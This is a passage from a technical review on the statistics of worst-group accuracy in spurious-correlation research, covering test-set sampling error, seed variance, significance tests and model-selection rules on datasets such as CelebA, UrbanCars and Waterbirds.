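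They attribute GroupDRO's weakness to putting too much weight on small or noisy groups, whereas Kim and colleagues attribute it to putting too little. Both could be right in different cases. If the network memorises a small group quickly, the group's loss drops and GroupDRO gives it little weight. If the group contains images that the network can't fit, its loss stays high and its weight keeps growing. Only Kim and colleagues show the weights, so their explanation is better supported, at least for MultiCelebA.

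SUBG's success with many styles doesn't mean that it can cope with many attributes. With K equally large classes, K styles and rare groups cut to a fraction μ of the dominant ones, SUBG keeps

$$\frac{K\mu}{1+(K-1)\mu}$$

of the data. At μ = 10% this rises from 18% with two styles to 57% with twelve. More styles leave SUBG with a larger share, whereas each new bias attribute at q = 5% leaves it with a tenth of what it had before.

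### Balancing a test set

A balanced test set has the same number of images in every group, so two groups with the same true accuracy have the same standard error. With real photographs, the rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so a balanced version could have at most 4 × 180 = 720 of the 19,962 images.

Cutting the test set down like this would leave the accuracy on blond men as uncertain as before and make the accuracies on the other three groups noisier. For a model that is 85% accurate on all four groups, the expected WGA would fall from about 83.7% to 82.3%. It is better to keep every image and report each group's accuracy with its own interval. Balancing a test set helps only if it adds images of the rare groups.

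Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study models with two shortcuts at once. They cut cars out of photographs and labelled types such as sedans and hatchbacks "urban" and types such as pickups and vans "country". Then they pasted each car onto an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, and added an urban or country object to its right. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

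In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the validation and test sets each matches half the time. The supplement to the published version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), gives 4,000 training images per class and 500 images in each of the other two sets, which works out as follows:

| Background and object | Share of training set | Training images per class | Test images per class |
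|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the car | 90.25% | 3,610 | 62 or 63 |
| Only the object matches | 4.75% | 190 | 62 or 63 |
| Only the background matches | 4.75% | 190 | 62 or 63 |
| Neither matches | 0.25% | 10 | 62 or 63 |

A test set with the training mix would need about 50,000 images to contain as many examples of the smallest groups as the balanced test set does. Adding a third attribute would require twice as many test images to keep balanced groups the same size, compared with 20 times as many to keep the smallest groups the same size under the training mix.

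Even so, 62 images per group is a small sample. One car changes a group's accuracy by 1.6 points, and at 80% accuracy the margin of error is ±10 points. A model that was 80% accurate on all eight groups would have an expected WGA of about 73%. Li and colleagues average their results over six seeds, so their printed scores can differ by less than 1.6 points, but averaging doesn't add test images.

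The 500 could also be a count per class, like the 4,000 for training. Each group would then have 125 images, so one image would change its accuracy by 0.8 points, and the margin would be ±7 points. Kim and colleagues report a score of 87.6% on CC for UrbanCars, which hints at 250 images per group instead. That score is exactly 219 out of 250, while the closest scores a single run on 125 images could give are 87.2% and 88.0%. An average over several runs on 125 images could also produce 87.6%, so the smaller count remains possible.

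### What synthetic images cost

Composite images are less varied than real ones. In UrbanCars, the square around the car is always half as wide as the image, and the square around the object is always a quarter as wide. *MiMu* (2025) criticises these fixed positions and sizes, and varies the font, size and position of its own artificial watermarks to better resemble real scenes. A shortcut that always appears in the same place may be easier to learn, or to remove, than one whose position varies, such as a cow in a field.

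The measured effect of an artificial cue can depend heavily on the cue's design. In *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues report that many carton images in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark, which models use to recognise cartons. To measure this reliance, they added a watermark to every validation image, so the score didn't depend on a rare group and had very little sampling error. A standard network lost 26.6 points of accuracy when the watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, but only 6.1 with Chinese numerals, 6.4 with the English word and 2.7 with the Japanese one. The researchers chose the first version partly because it caused the largest drop and partly because it looked most like the real watermarks.

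Image quality can also affect worst-group accuracy. Mussard and colleagues checked the quality of their images by training classifiers on stylised and original photographs of the same classes. For every style they kept, accuracy on the stylised images was more than 80% of the accuracy on the originals. That still allows a noticeable loss, and if some styles damage the images more than others, the worst group may be the one with the worst images. They acknowledge that their technique can leave visible flaws, but they chose it because it takes 0.02 seconds per image, while a better-looking method takes over a minute. For their 2.86 million images, that is 16 hours compared with more than five years on the same machine.

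Synthetic training images have the same weakness. Yazdan Parast and colleagues point out that debiasing methods which generate extra examples depend on how good and how controllable those examples are. Kim and colleagues built MultiCelebA from real photographs to avoid this problem, but the rare groups still have few images.

### Averaging over groups doesn't escape scarcity

Unbiased accuracy seems like a way around small test groups, since it doesn't depend on a single one. But the small groups count as much as the large ones. If the groups' measurement errors are independent, its variance over m groups is

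$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Unbiased}) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{g}\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g},$$

where p_g is the true accuracy on group g and n_g now counts its test images. Small values of n_g dominate the sum. With the CelebA accuracies from Yi and colleagues, the standard error of unbiased accuracy is 0.9 points, and the 180 blond men account for 96% of the variance, although they make up 0.9% of the test set.

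For independent binary attributes the sum has a simple form. Take two equally common classes, N test images in the natural mix and the same accuracy p on every group. Each attribute contributes a factor of 1/q to the groups that conflict with it and 1/(1 − q) to those that don't, and these add up to 1/(q(1 − q)). Using the expected group sizes gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Unbiased}) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}\right)^{k}.$$

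At q = 5%, each added attribute multiplies the variance of unbiased accuracy by 5.3 and its standard error by 2.3. The standard error for the smallest group grows by a factor of 4.5, so unbiased accuracy is more stable. In a balanced test set, q is 50% and both factors for unbiased accuracy are 1, so adding attributes does not reduce its precision until some groups are empty.

If a test set of 19,962 faces had the same group proportions as MultiCelebA's training set, it would measure unbiased accuracy about as precisely as 510 faces divided equally among the eight groups. UrbanCars achieves similar precision with its 500 test images. In the face test set, the smallest group would have about 12 images and would contribute two-thirds of the variance in the accuracy estimate.

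Unbiased accuracy averages over all groups instead of selecting the unluckiest one, so it avoids WGA's downward bias. But averaging also makes a real failure on one group harder to see, especially when there are many groups. If a model is 80% accurate on every group except one, where it gets everything wrong, its unbiased accuracy is 70% with eight groups and 78.75% with 64.

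## What do repeated seeds and standard deviations show?

They show how much a score changes when someone trains the model again and scores it on the same test images. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Papers usually train with a few seeds and print the mean and the standard deviation (SD), as in 82.6 ± 1.0. A small SD makes a worst-group score look precise, but a score can vary for at least four reasons:

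- Training: another seed gives a slightly different model.
- Test images: another sample from the same population gives the same model a different accuracy.
- The split or subsample: many studies choose at random which images to train on, or which classes to include.
- Tuning: researchers pick settings such as the learning rate by trying several, and another search could have ended elsewhere.

If the runs differ only in their seed, their SD captures only the first.

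### Seeds and test images together

Suppose a group has n test images, and we average its accuracy over R runs. Let s be the SD between runs on the same images, and let πᵢ be the share of all possible seeds that would get image i right. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var} \;=\; \frac{s^2}{R}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{s^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

where p is the average accuracy. The first term comes from training and the second from the test images. The approximation is good when different runs mostly get the same images right. When they don't, it slightly overstates the variance.

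If a model's accuracy on a group of 50 test images is 83%, with an SD of 1 point across three runs, the seeds contribute a standard error of 1/√3, or about 0.6 points, and the test images contribute 5.3 points. Because the variances add, the total standard error is also about 5.3 points, and a thousand more seeds would hardly change it. With three runs, the group would need about 4,200 test images for the two contributions to be equal.

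The next table applies the formula to worst-group scores that Kim and colleagues list for the two standard datasets. It assumes that each score comes from three runs and that the worst groups are CelebA's 180 blond men and Waterbirds' 642 waterbirds on land.

| Dataset and method | WGA ± SD | Standard error from seeds | From test images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
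| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 89.9 ± 0.6% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The test images contribute more in every row, even though these datasets have only one bias attribute and fairly large test groups.

Seeds matter more when comparing studies that share a test set. Yi and colleagues measured 41.8% for ERM on CelebA's blond men, 6 points below the figure in the table. If both studies used the official test set, they tested on the same 180 men, so the sampling of test images can't explain the gap. Seeds could, because with an SD of 3.7 points between runs, the difference between a single run and a mean of three has a standard error of 4.3 points.

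The SD between seeds also depends on the test set. A new seed changes the model's answers on borderline images, and in a small test set these changes don't cancel out, so two equally good models can get different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, 1,000 times on a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version of BERT, the test error had an SD of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated SD of the true error was 0.21. About 93% of the variance therefore came from which test examples each run happened to get right, not from differences in true error. For the larger version the two SDs were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences in true error.

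### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

A number after ± can mean any of these three. The SD describes single runs. The standard error, SD/√R, describes the mean of R runs and shrinks as R grows. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{x}\;\pm\;t_{R-1}\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where t comes from Student's distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces the usual 1.96 because the SD is itself an estimate. With three runs, t is 4.30.

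An SD estimated from three runs is also imprecise. If the scores are roughly normal, (R − 1)SD²/σ², where σ is the true SD, follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the last column below.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 SD | ± 2.5 SD | 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured SD |
| 5 | 0.45 SD | ± 1.2 SD | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
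| 10 | 0.32 SD | ± 0.7 SD | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 50 | 0.14 SD | ± 0.3 SD | 0.8 to 1.2 times |

A result of 82.6 ± 1.0 from three runs thus has an interval from 80.1% to 85.1%, not counting the uncertainty from the test images. Alavi reports a mean of 60.3% and an SD of 12.5 points for one method on UrbanCars, also from three seeds, which gives an interval from 29% to 91%.

Very small SDs are also suspect. On MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues report 80.8 ± 0.0% on the CG pattern for upweighting, and 79.2 ± 6.0% on GC for the same three models. The 0.0 is probably a coincidence, since accuracy on CG is unlikely to stay fixed across models when accuracy on GC varies this much.

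Reporting a mean and SD instead of individual scores can also hide a failed run. DebiAN, a method that searches for biases without labels, averaged 66.8 ± 34.1% accuracy over three runs on MultiCelebA's natural mix. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, one run must have scored 32% or less while the other two averaged at least 84%.

The ± sign can mean different things within one table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, tested methods on six versions of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. For each version, the ± gives the SD of the WGA. In the "Average" column, it gives the spread across the six versions, according to the caption. ERM's average is 64.9 ± 11.3%, but the SDs in its row imply that an average of one run per version would vary by only about 1 point from one repeat to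 the next.

SDs can differ widely between studies of the same method. For Correct-N-Contrast (CnC), which trains without group labels, Kim and colleagues report a WGA of 88.5 ± 0.3% on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues report 86.5 ± 5.9%. If both used three runs, chance alone would produce such different SDs less than 1% of the time. Differences in set-up or tuning probably contributed, but we can't tell how much from the SDs.

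### A significance test with three runs

On the CC pattern of MultiCelebA, where gender and age both mislead, the method of Kim and colleagues scored 82.6 ± 1.0% and upweighting 78.7 ± 3.6%. Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming equal SDs. It divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{82.6-78.7}{\sqrt{1.0^2/3+3.6^2/3}}=\frac{3.9}{2.16}\approx 1.8.$$

The degrees of freedom are

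$$\frac{(1.0^2/3+3.6^2/3)^2}{\dfrac{(1.0^2/3)^2}{2}+\dfrac{(3.6^2/3)^2}{2}}\approx 2.3.$$

With 2.3 degrees of freedom, t must be at least about 3.8 for significance at the 5% level, so this difference is not significant (p is about 0.2). The table gives the same test for other methods, including LISA, which trains on blends of two images.

| Compared with | Accuracy on CC | Lead of Kim and colleagues' method | t | 95% interval for the lead |
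|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 74.6 ± 0.4% | 8.0 points | 12.9 | 5.8 to 10.2 |
| Upsampling | 75.6 ± 1.2% | 7.0 | 7.8 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| LISA | 77.6 ± 2.6% | 5.0 | 3.1 | −0.6 to 10.6 |
| SUBG | 78.0 ± 1.2% | 4.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 to 7.1 |
| Upweighting | 78.7 ± 3.6% | 3.9 | 1.8 | −4.3 to 12.1 |

Three runs are too few to tell whether the method is better than upweighting, worse, or equally good, since the interval runs from a deficit of 4 points to a lead of 12. If the measured SDs are right, about ten runs of each method would have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 3.9 points. The lead over SUBG is significant and the larger lead over LISA isn't, because LISA's three runs happened to differ more. An SD from three runs is a poor estimate of the true one.

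Two differences from the section on balanced sampling fail the same test. GroupDRO's lead of 4.2 points on Multi-Color MNIST (52.3 ± 2.6% against 48.1 ± 0.3%) gives a t of 2.8, below the required value of about 4.2. In the ablation, the gradient term alone scored 82.3 ± 3.2% and the other term alone scored 78.0 ± 1.7%, which gives a t of 2.1, below the required value of about 3.2. The evidence that the gradient term accounts for most of the improvement is therefore weak.

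All of these tests treat the test images as fixed, so even a t of 12.9 only shows that more seeds would probably give the same ranking on the same images.

### Comparing two methods on the same images

A comparison has to include test-set sampling error to show whether a ranking would hold for new images. Part of this error cancels when both methods are evaluated on the same images, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores.

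Let b be the share of images that only method A gets right, and c the share that only method B gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Images that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose A gets 168 of 200 images right and B gets 158, and that 13 images are right only for A and 3 only for B. The paired standard error is 2.0 points, so A's lead of 5 points has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.9. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would nearly double the standard error to 3.9 points and widen the interval to −2.6 to 12.6. With only 16 disagreements, an exact test is safer. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would have a probability of 2%.

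With several seeds per method, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Save whether each run got each test image right.
2. For each image, subtract the share of B's runs that got it right from the share of A's.
3. Average these differences over the group. Their SD divided by √n is the standard error from the test images.
4. Add the variance from the seeds, s²/R for each method, and take the square root of the total.

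Comparing two methods on worst-group accuracy requires a bootstrap instead, because their worst groups may differ. Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 resamples of their test examples, keeping the number in each combination of group and label fixed, and scored every prompt on the same resamples. The minimum over groups is still biased downward in a bootstrap like this, and the bias cancels in the comparison only if it is equally large for both methods.

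Pairing helps more when the methods agree more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared all pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p)/n, where p is accuracy and n is the number of test examples. The variance would be twice as large for two equally accurate models on separate test sets, so pairing typically cut the standard error by about 30%.

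Researchers can also pair results by seed if both methods start from the same initial weights or see the images in the same order. *GRIT* (2025) did this with ten seeds to compare its training method with a close rival. The difference in WGA was 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.0. The appendix states that such intervals measure training variability on fixed test examples, a clarification that would be useful in most papers that report a ±.

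### From one run to a thousand

Accuracy on rare cases can vary much more between seeds than average accuracy does. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but it ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where a shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer. Earlier work on what BERT learns about language had usually relied on one fine-tuning run, and at most ten.

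The choice of metric also matters for image models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied the share of inputs for which a program can prove that small changes won't alter the model's answer. The SD over ten seeds was 28.8%. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study with 50 seeds, where ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had an SD of 0.1%. So a small SD for average accuracy isn't evidence that the worst-group score is stable.

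Studies with several bias attributes have mostly used few runs. Kim and colleagues used three seeds and reported standard deviations for MultiCelebA, but reported none for UrbanCars. Shrestha and colleagues used three seeds on Biased MNIST but only one run each on CelebA and GQA-OOD. Their two best methods on CelebA had unbiased accuracies of 88.6% and 88.5%. Even if results didn't vary between seeds, a test-set standard error of nearly one percentage point would be too large for this 0.1-point gap to show which method is better.

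More runs help most when they vary more than the seed. Mussard and colleagues used ten subsamples of a dataset, each with different classes and styles, and five seeds per subsample, which gave 50 runs per configuration in one of their experiments. These runs are not 50 independent results, because runs on the same subsample share its classes and styles. If τ is the SD between subsamples and s the SD between seeds, the mean has variance

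$$\frac{\tau^2}{10}+\frac{s^2}{50}.$$

With τ = 6 points and s = 3, the standard error is 1.9. Dividing the overall SD by √50 would give about 0.95, half the correct value.

In the main benchmark, each method had 15 tuning runs followed by five runs with the best settings. The error bars show the standard error over those last five runs, so they leave out variation from the tuning. Including it would mean repeating the whole search five times, for 80 runs per method instead of 20. The original experiments already took roughly 5,000 GPU hours, which probably explains why the search wasn't repeated.

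Results also depend on how the data is split into training and test sets. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested methods meant to make predictions fairer on tables of personal data, such as credit records. They randomly divided each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They did this for ten random divisions, keeping the settings fixed across all 100 splits. The fairness measure varied so widely that the same method made one dataset's predictions fairer on some splits and less fair on others. The 100 results are again not independent, because the training sets overlap and each example is tested ten times.

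It is best to report different sources of variation separately. Octadion and colleagues used five training seeds and ten random splits for setting their thresholds. They kept the two separate because most of the pooled variation in accuracy would have been evaluation noise.

### Models without a training seed

Zero-shot classifiers have no training run to repeat, because they are published models applied to a new task without further training. Vision-language models classify this way by choosing the class whose text description is closest to the image. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each model has one published version and gives the same answer for the same image and descriptions, so it has one WGA per dataset and no SD over seeds.

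The ± in the summary tables shows the spread between models, not the uncertainty of any one score. For example, 77.0 ± 10.1% describes the UrbanCars scores of the models trained on the DFN-5B dataset.

That uncertainty comes from the test images, and one can estimate it from the scores. All but one of the UrbanCars scores reported for single models are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that the lowest-scoring group has 250 images. (Full groups in UrbanCars appear to be smaller than that, so the reported score may be the minimum over patterns that combine both classes.) With 250 images, a score of 86.4% has a Wilson interval from 81.6% to 90.1%. Another strong model scored 84.8%, which is just four fewer correct images.

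Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differ only in size, and the larger model's WGA on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. The changes in their table have an SD of 24 points, so the standard error would be 4.8 points even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, because many share a model. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each of the 11 matched sets gives an average drop of 10.8 points, with an interval from a drop of 23 to a gain of 2. Larger models may well do worse on UrbanCars, but the evidence is not conclusive.

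Sampling of test images can't explain single changes as large as 48 points. The randomness of the original training might explain some of them, but checking this requires training the same model again. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT and fine-tuned each one five times per task. It showed that a published model can be unusual among models trained the same way. The original BERT fell within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than all 25 on another.

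Users of a zero-shot model can at least vary the text descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues switched to 80 standard templates, the correlation between model size and WGA on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. They regard the overall trend as unchanged, but in their table a correlation of 0.19 is significant at the 1% level and one of 0.05 is not significant, so whether size appears to matter depends on the choice of descriptions.

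Language models that choose their words at random add another source of variation, because they can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this prediction noise and found that, in paired comparisons, it is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Marchenko and Somov turned this randomness off and reported test-set uncertainty.

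### What to report

A reader can judge a worst-group score if the paper gives:

- the number of training and test images in every group, including the empty ones;
- each group's accuracy with a 95% interval for its finite test set;
- the number of runs and what changed between them (seed, split, tuning or text descriptions), with the single scores if there are fewer than five;
- whether the ± is an SD, a standard error or a confidence interval;
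- for a claim that one method beats another, the paired difference with its own interval.

The ERM result on CelebA can be reported in two sentences: "The worst group is blond men, with 180 test images and 1,387 training images. Mean accuracy over three seeds is 47.8% (SD 3.7), and the 95% interval for the test set is 40.6% to 55.1%."

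## Is worst-group accuracy safe for choosing between models?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is reasonably safe for choosing between models when there are four groups and the smallest has a few hundred validation images, but much less so when there are dozens of groups or the smallest has only a handful of images. Researchers usually try several learning rates, penalties and other settings (hyperparameters), save the model at several points during training, and keep the version with the highest WGA on a validation set. Noise in the score therefore affects which model they keep.

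### How many images the choice rests on

| Validation set | Images in the smallest group | Effect of one image | Standard error at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 182 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Waterbirds, standard version | 133 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Waterbirds with the training mix | 13 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Half of the set with 13 | 6 or 7 | 14 to 17 | about 14 |

Mussard and colleagues count 831 images in the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, with 56 for training and 642 for testing, which leaves 133 for validation. Holstege and colleagues use the version with 13 validation images in this group, where the background is as misleading in validation as in training. For DFR, the last-layer method, they choose among 24 penalties by WGA on half of the validation set. With seven waterbirds on land in that half, the group's accuracy can take only eight values, so if this is always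 the worst group, many of the 24 penalties must tie.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately kept the bias in their validation data, as someone with scarce medical images would have to. They concluded that having too few minority examples made the choice of models and hyperparameters unreliable. They decided when to stop training by the average of the group accuracies rather than the lowest, so switching to the average doesn't solve the problem when groups are this small.

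### The best of fifteen

Suppose that fifteen configurations all have a true accuracy of 85% on the worst group, and that this group is far enough below the others to determine the WGA. The highest of fifteen independent normal scores is on average 1.74 standard errors above the mean. The best-scoring configuration would therefore score about 89% with CelebA's 182 validation images, and about 90% with 133 images. With 13 bird images, there is an 86% chance that at least one configuration would classify all of them correctly, and the highest score would average 99%.

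The winner still has a true accuracy of 85%, which is what it will average on new test images. The drop from validation to test can look like overfitting even though all fifteen models are equally good.

If all the models are equally accurate, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but real candidates differ. Suppose one of the fifteen has a true accuracy of 90% and the rest have 85%. With 182 images, the better model scores highest about 60% of the time. With 13 images and ties broken at random, this falls to 13%, compared with 7% for picking a model at random.

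These figures assume independent scores. In practice, all the candidates are scored on the same validation images, so some of the random error is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. If half of the variance is shared, the winner on 182 images scores about 88%, and the better model wins more than 80% of the time.

Choosing the model with the highest of several noisy worst-group accuracies (WGAs) tends to inflate the winning score. When several groups have accuracies near the lowest, taking the minimum biases each WGA downward, which counteracts this inflation. The winning validation score can then be above or below the model's true WGA, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy to expect.

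### Three selection rules on Stylized Meta-Album

Mussard and colleagues propose choosing models by top-M worst-group accuracy, the mean of the M lowest group accuracies. With M = 3 and 64 equally difficult groups, the standard deviation of this score is about a third lower than that of the lowest accuracy alone. Averaging three independent scores would reduce it more, but the three lowest accuracies are positively correlated.

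The test of the rule used SUBG on datasets with K classes and K visual styles. Each search tried 50 settings, guided by plain accuracy, worst-group accuracy (WGA) or the top-3 score on the validation set. The table gives the WGA on the test set. Each entry is the average of 50 runs, and the ± value is a standard error.

| Dataset | K | Selected by accuracy | Selected by WGA | Selected by top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
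| Airplanes | 2 | 50.9 ± 4.3% | 52.6 ± 4.0% | 55.2 ± 5.0% |
| | 4 | 76.4 ± 1.7% | 69.4 ± 2.0% | 70.7 ± 2.7% |
| | 8 | 19.8 ± 2.1% | 21.5 ± 1.1% | 22.7 ± 2.3% |
| Birds | 2 | 84.0 ± 2.4% | 84.2 ± 2.3% | 84.9 ± 2.4% |
| | 4 | 92.9 ± 0.6% | 93.5 ± 0.5% | 92.1 ± 0.8% |
| | 8 | 85.3 ± 3.4% | 84.2 ± 3.2% | 94.2 ± 0.2% |
| Dogs | 2 | 45.2 ± 4.3% | 46.5 ± 4.0% | 48.3 ± 4.0% |
| | 4 | 53.1 ± 2.7% | 50.1 ± 3.9% | 49.7 ± 3.9% |
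| | 8 | 31.2 ± 1.4% | 34.9 ± 1.5% | 34.3 ± 1.4% |
| Plt-Net (plants) | 2 | 81.6 ± 0.9% | 78.6 ± 1.6% | 82.5 ± 1.0% |
| | 4 | 80.7 ± 1.5% | 83.2 ± 0.4% | 83.0 ± 0.9% |
| | 8 | 64.3 ± 1.6% | 59.5 ± 1.0% | 66.9 ± 1.0% |
| Resisc (aerial images) | 2 | 65.9 ± 1.9% | 67.0 ± 2.6% | 63.6 ± 3.2% |
| | 4 | 62.0 ± 2.6% | 58.3 ± 2.7% | 63.2 ± 2.4% |
| | 8 | 56.9 ± 1.1% | 55.5 ± 1.6% | 59.1 ± 1.2% |
| Textures | 2 | 46.3 ± 5.4% | 54.3 ± 4.7% | 50.1 ± 5.1% |
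| | 4 | 30.1 ± 2.9% | 33.3 ± 3.1% | 40.0 ± 2.5% |
| | 8 | 5.4 ± 0.8% | 4.3 ± 0.9% | 6.6 ± 1.0% |

At K = 8, the top-3 rule did better than WGA on every dataset except Dogs, by 4 points on average. Only the gains on Birds (10.0 points) and Plt-Net (7.3) are clearly too large to be explained by their standard errors. At K = 4, the top-3 rule did better on three datasets and worse on three. At K = 2, there are only four groups, so averaging three of them is nearly the same as averaging all four.

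With 64 groups (K = 8), tuning for plain accuracy also gave a higher WGA than tuning for WGA itself on four of the six datasets, though only the lead on Plt-Net (4.8 points) is convincing. Tuning for WGA was therefore not a dependable way to get a high WGA in this setting.

The large gain on Birds may come from avoiding unstable settings that fail on certain seeds, rather than from reducing noise in the minimum. If each standard error is an SD divided by √50, single runs had an SD of about 23 points when selected by WGA and 1.4 when selected by the top-3 score. A spread of 23 points around a mean of 84% suggests that most runs did well and a few failed badly. Runs selected by plain accuracy varied just as much, even though plain accuracy is an average over all 64 groups and so has little sampling noise. Repeating the searches would show whether the top-3 rule reliably avoids unstable settings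 or did so here by chance.

### A search that sees only zeros

The validation score also guides the search itself. Mussard and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which works in a loop:

1. Train a model with some settings and score it on the validation set.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Try the settings that look most promising, either because the predicted score is high or because it is very uncertain.

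A search guided by worst-group accuracy (WGA) works only if the scores differ between settings. Suppose one learning rate gives a model that gets every example wrong in one of 64 groups, and another gives a model that does so in 40. Both models have a WGA of zero. If nearly every setting scores zero, the search's predicted scores barely vary, so it can do little more than spread its trials around. An occasional lucky score above zero can lead it to run more trials among poor settings.

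The top-3 score distinguishes more models, since it is zero only when at least three groups have zero accuracy. It still can't distinguish a model with three zero-accuracy groups from one with forty. On Textures at K = 8, test WGA was below 7% whichever of the three rules was used.

### Can an average hide the worst group?

Suppose model A's three lowest group accuracies are 40%, 70% and 70%, and model B's are 55%, 58% and 61%. The top-3 rule selects A because its mean is 60%, compared with 58% for B. But A's worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower, so A is the wrong choice for anyone who cares about the worst group.

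Mussard and colleagues use the top-3 score only for tuning and selection, and judge the final model by its WGA on the test set. If the rule often chose models like A, it would lose on test WGA, but it didn't at K = 8. This is good evidence that the rule selects well on those datasets, but it could still choose a model like A in any single case, so the accuracy of the chosen model's lowest group needs checking before anyone uses it.

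### Deciding the weights in advance

WGA puts all its weight on one group, and a different group may get that weight for each candidate. Shrestha and colleagues instead fix the weights beforehand with a number α. If p_g is the share of examples in group g, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}(g)}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 1 the groups count in proportion to their size in training, and at α = 0 they count equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. Values in between move gradually from one to the other. Negative values favour rare groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias. With the CelebA training proportions, the weight on blond men changes as follows:

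| α | Weight on blond men |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 25% |
| −0.5 | 65% |
| −1 | 91% |

Because the weights don't depend on the scores, Acc(α) avoids the downward bias of a minimum. But it relies on rarer groups being harder. As α becomes more negative, Acc(α) approaches the accuracy on the smallest group, which may not be the group with the lowest accuracy. An empty group has no defined weight when α is negative.

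Shrestha and colleagues trained nine models per method, one for each combination of three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They then selected one of the nine at each of seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, test accuracy on blond men generally varied widely with α, while average accuracy over the other groups varied less. Upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi were the most sensitive to α. IRM and LNL were the most stable, but neither improved on ordinary training.

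A published result for one of these methods may therefore depend heavily on the mix of groups in the validation set. The experiment can't measure this effect precisely, because each CelebA model was trained only once and the test set has only 180 blond men.

Learning from Failure (LfF) also shows how much the choice of target matters. It trains one model to exploit the bias and gives more weight to the images that this model finds hard. Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on the rarest CelebA group but low accuracy on the others when they used LfF's published bias-amplification setting of 0.7. A setting of 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy, but someone who checked only the rarest group could easily have kept the 0.7 model.

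On Biased MNIST, which has seven biases, the same combination of learning rate and weight decay worked best for every method. Other settings lowered accuracy on both common and rare groups, so the choice of α mattered less than finding settings that worked at all.

### Selecting by class when there are no group labels

Computing WGA requires a label for every bias attribute in the validation set. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggested a selector that needs only class labels. The benchmark covered over 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six of those datasets, it compared rules for deciding when to stop training with an oracle that always picks the stopping point with the best WGA. The table gives each rule's average loss in test WGA compared with the oracle.

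| Stop when this is best on the validation set | Average loss | Loss on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| F1 score of the worst class (combines precision and recall) | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| AUROC (how well the model ranks examples) | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 |

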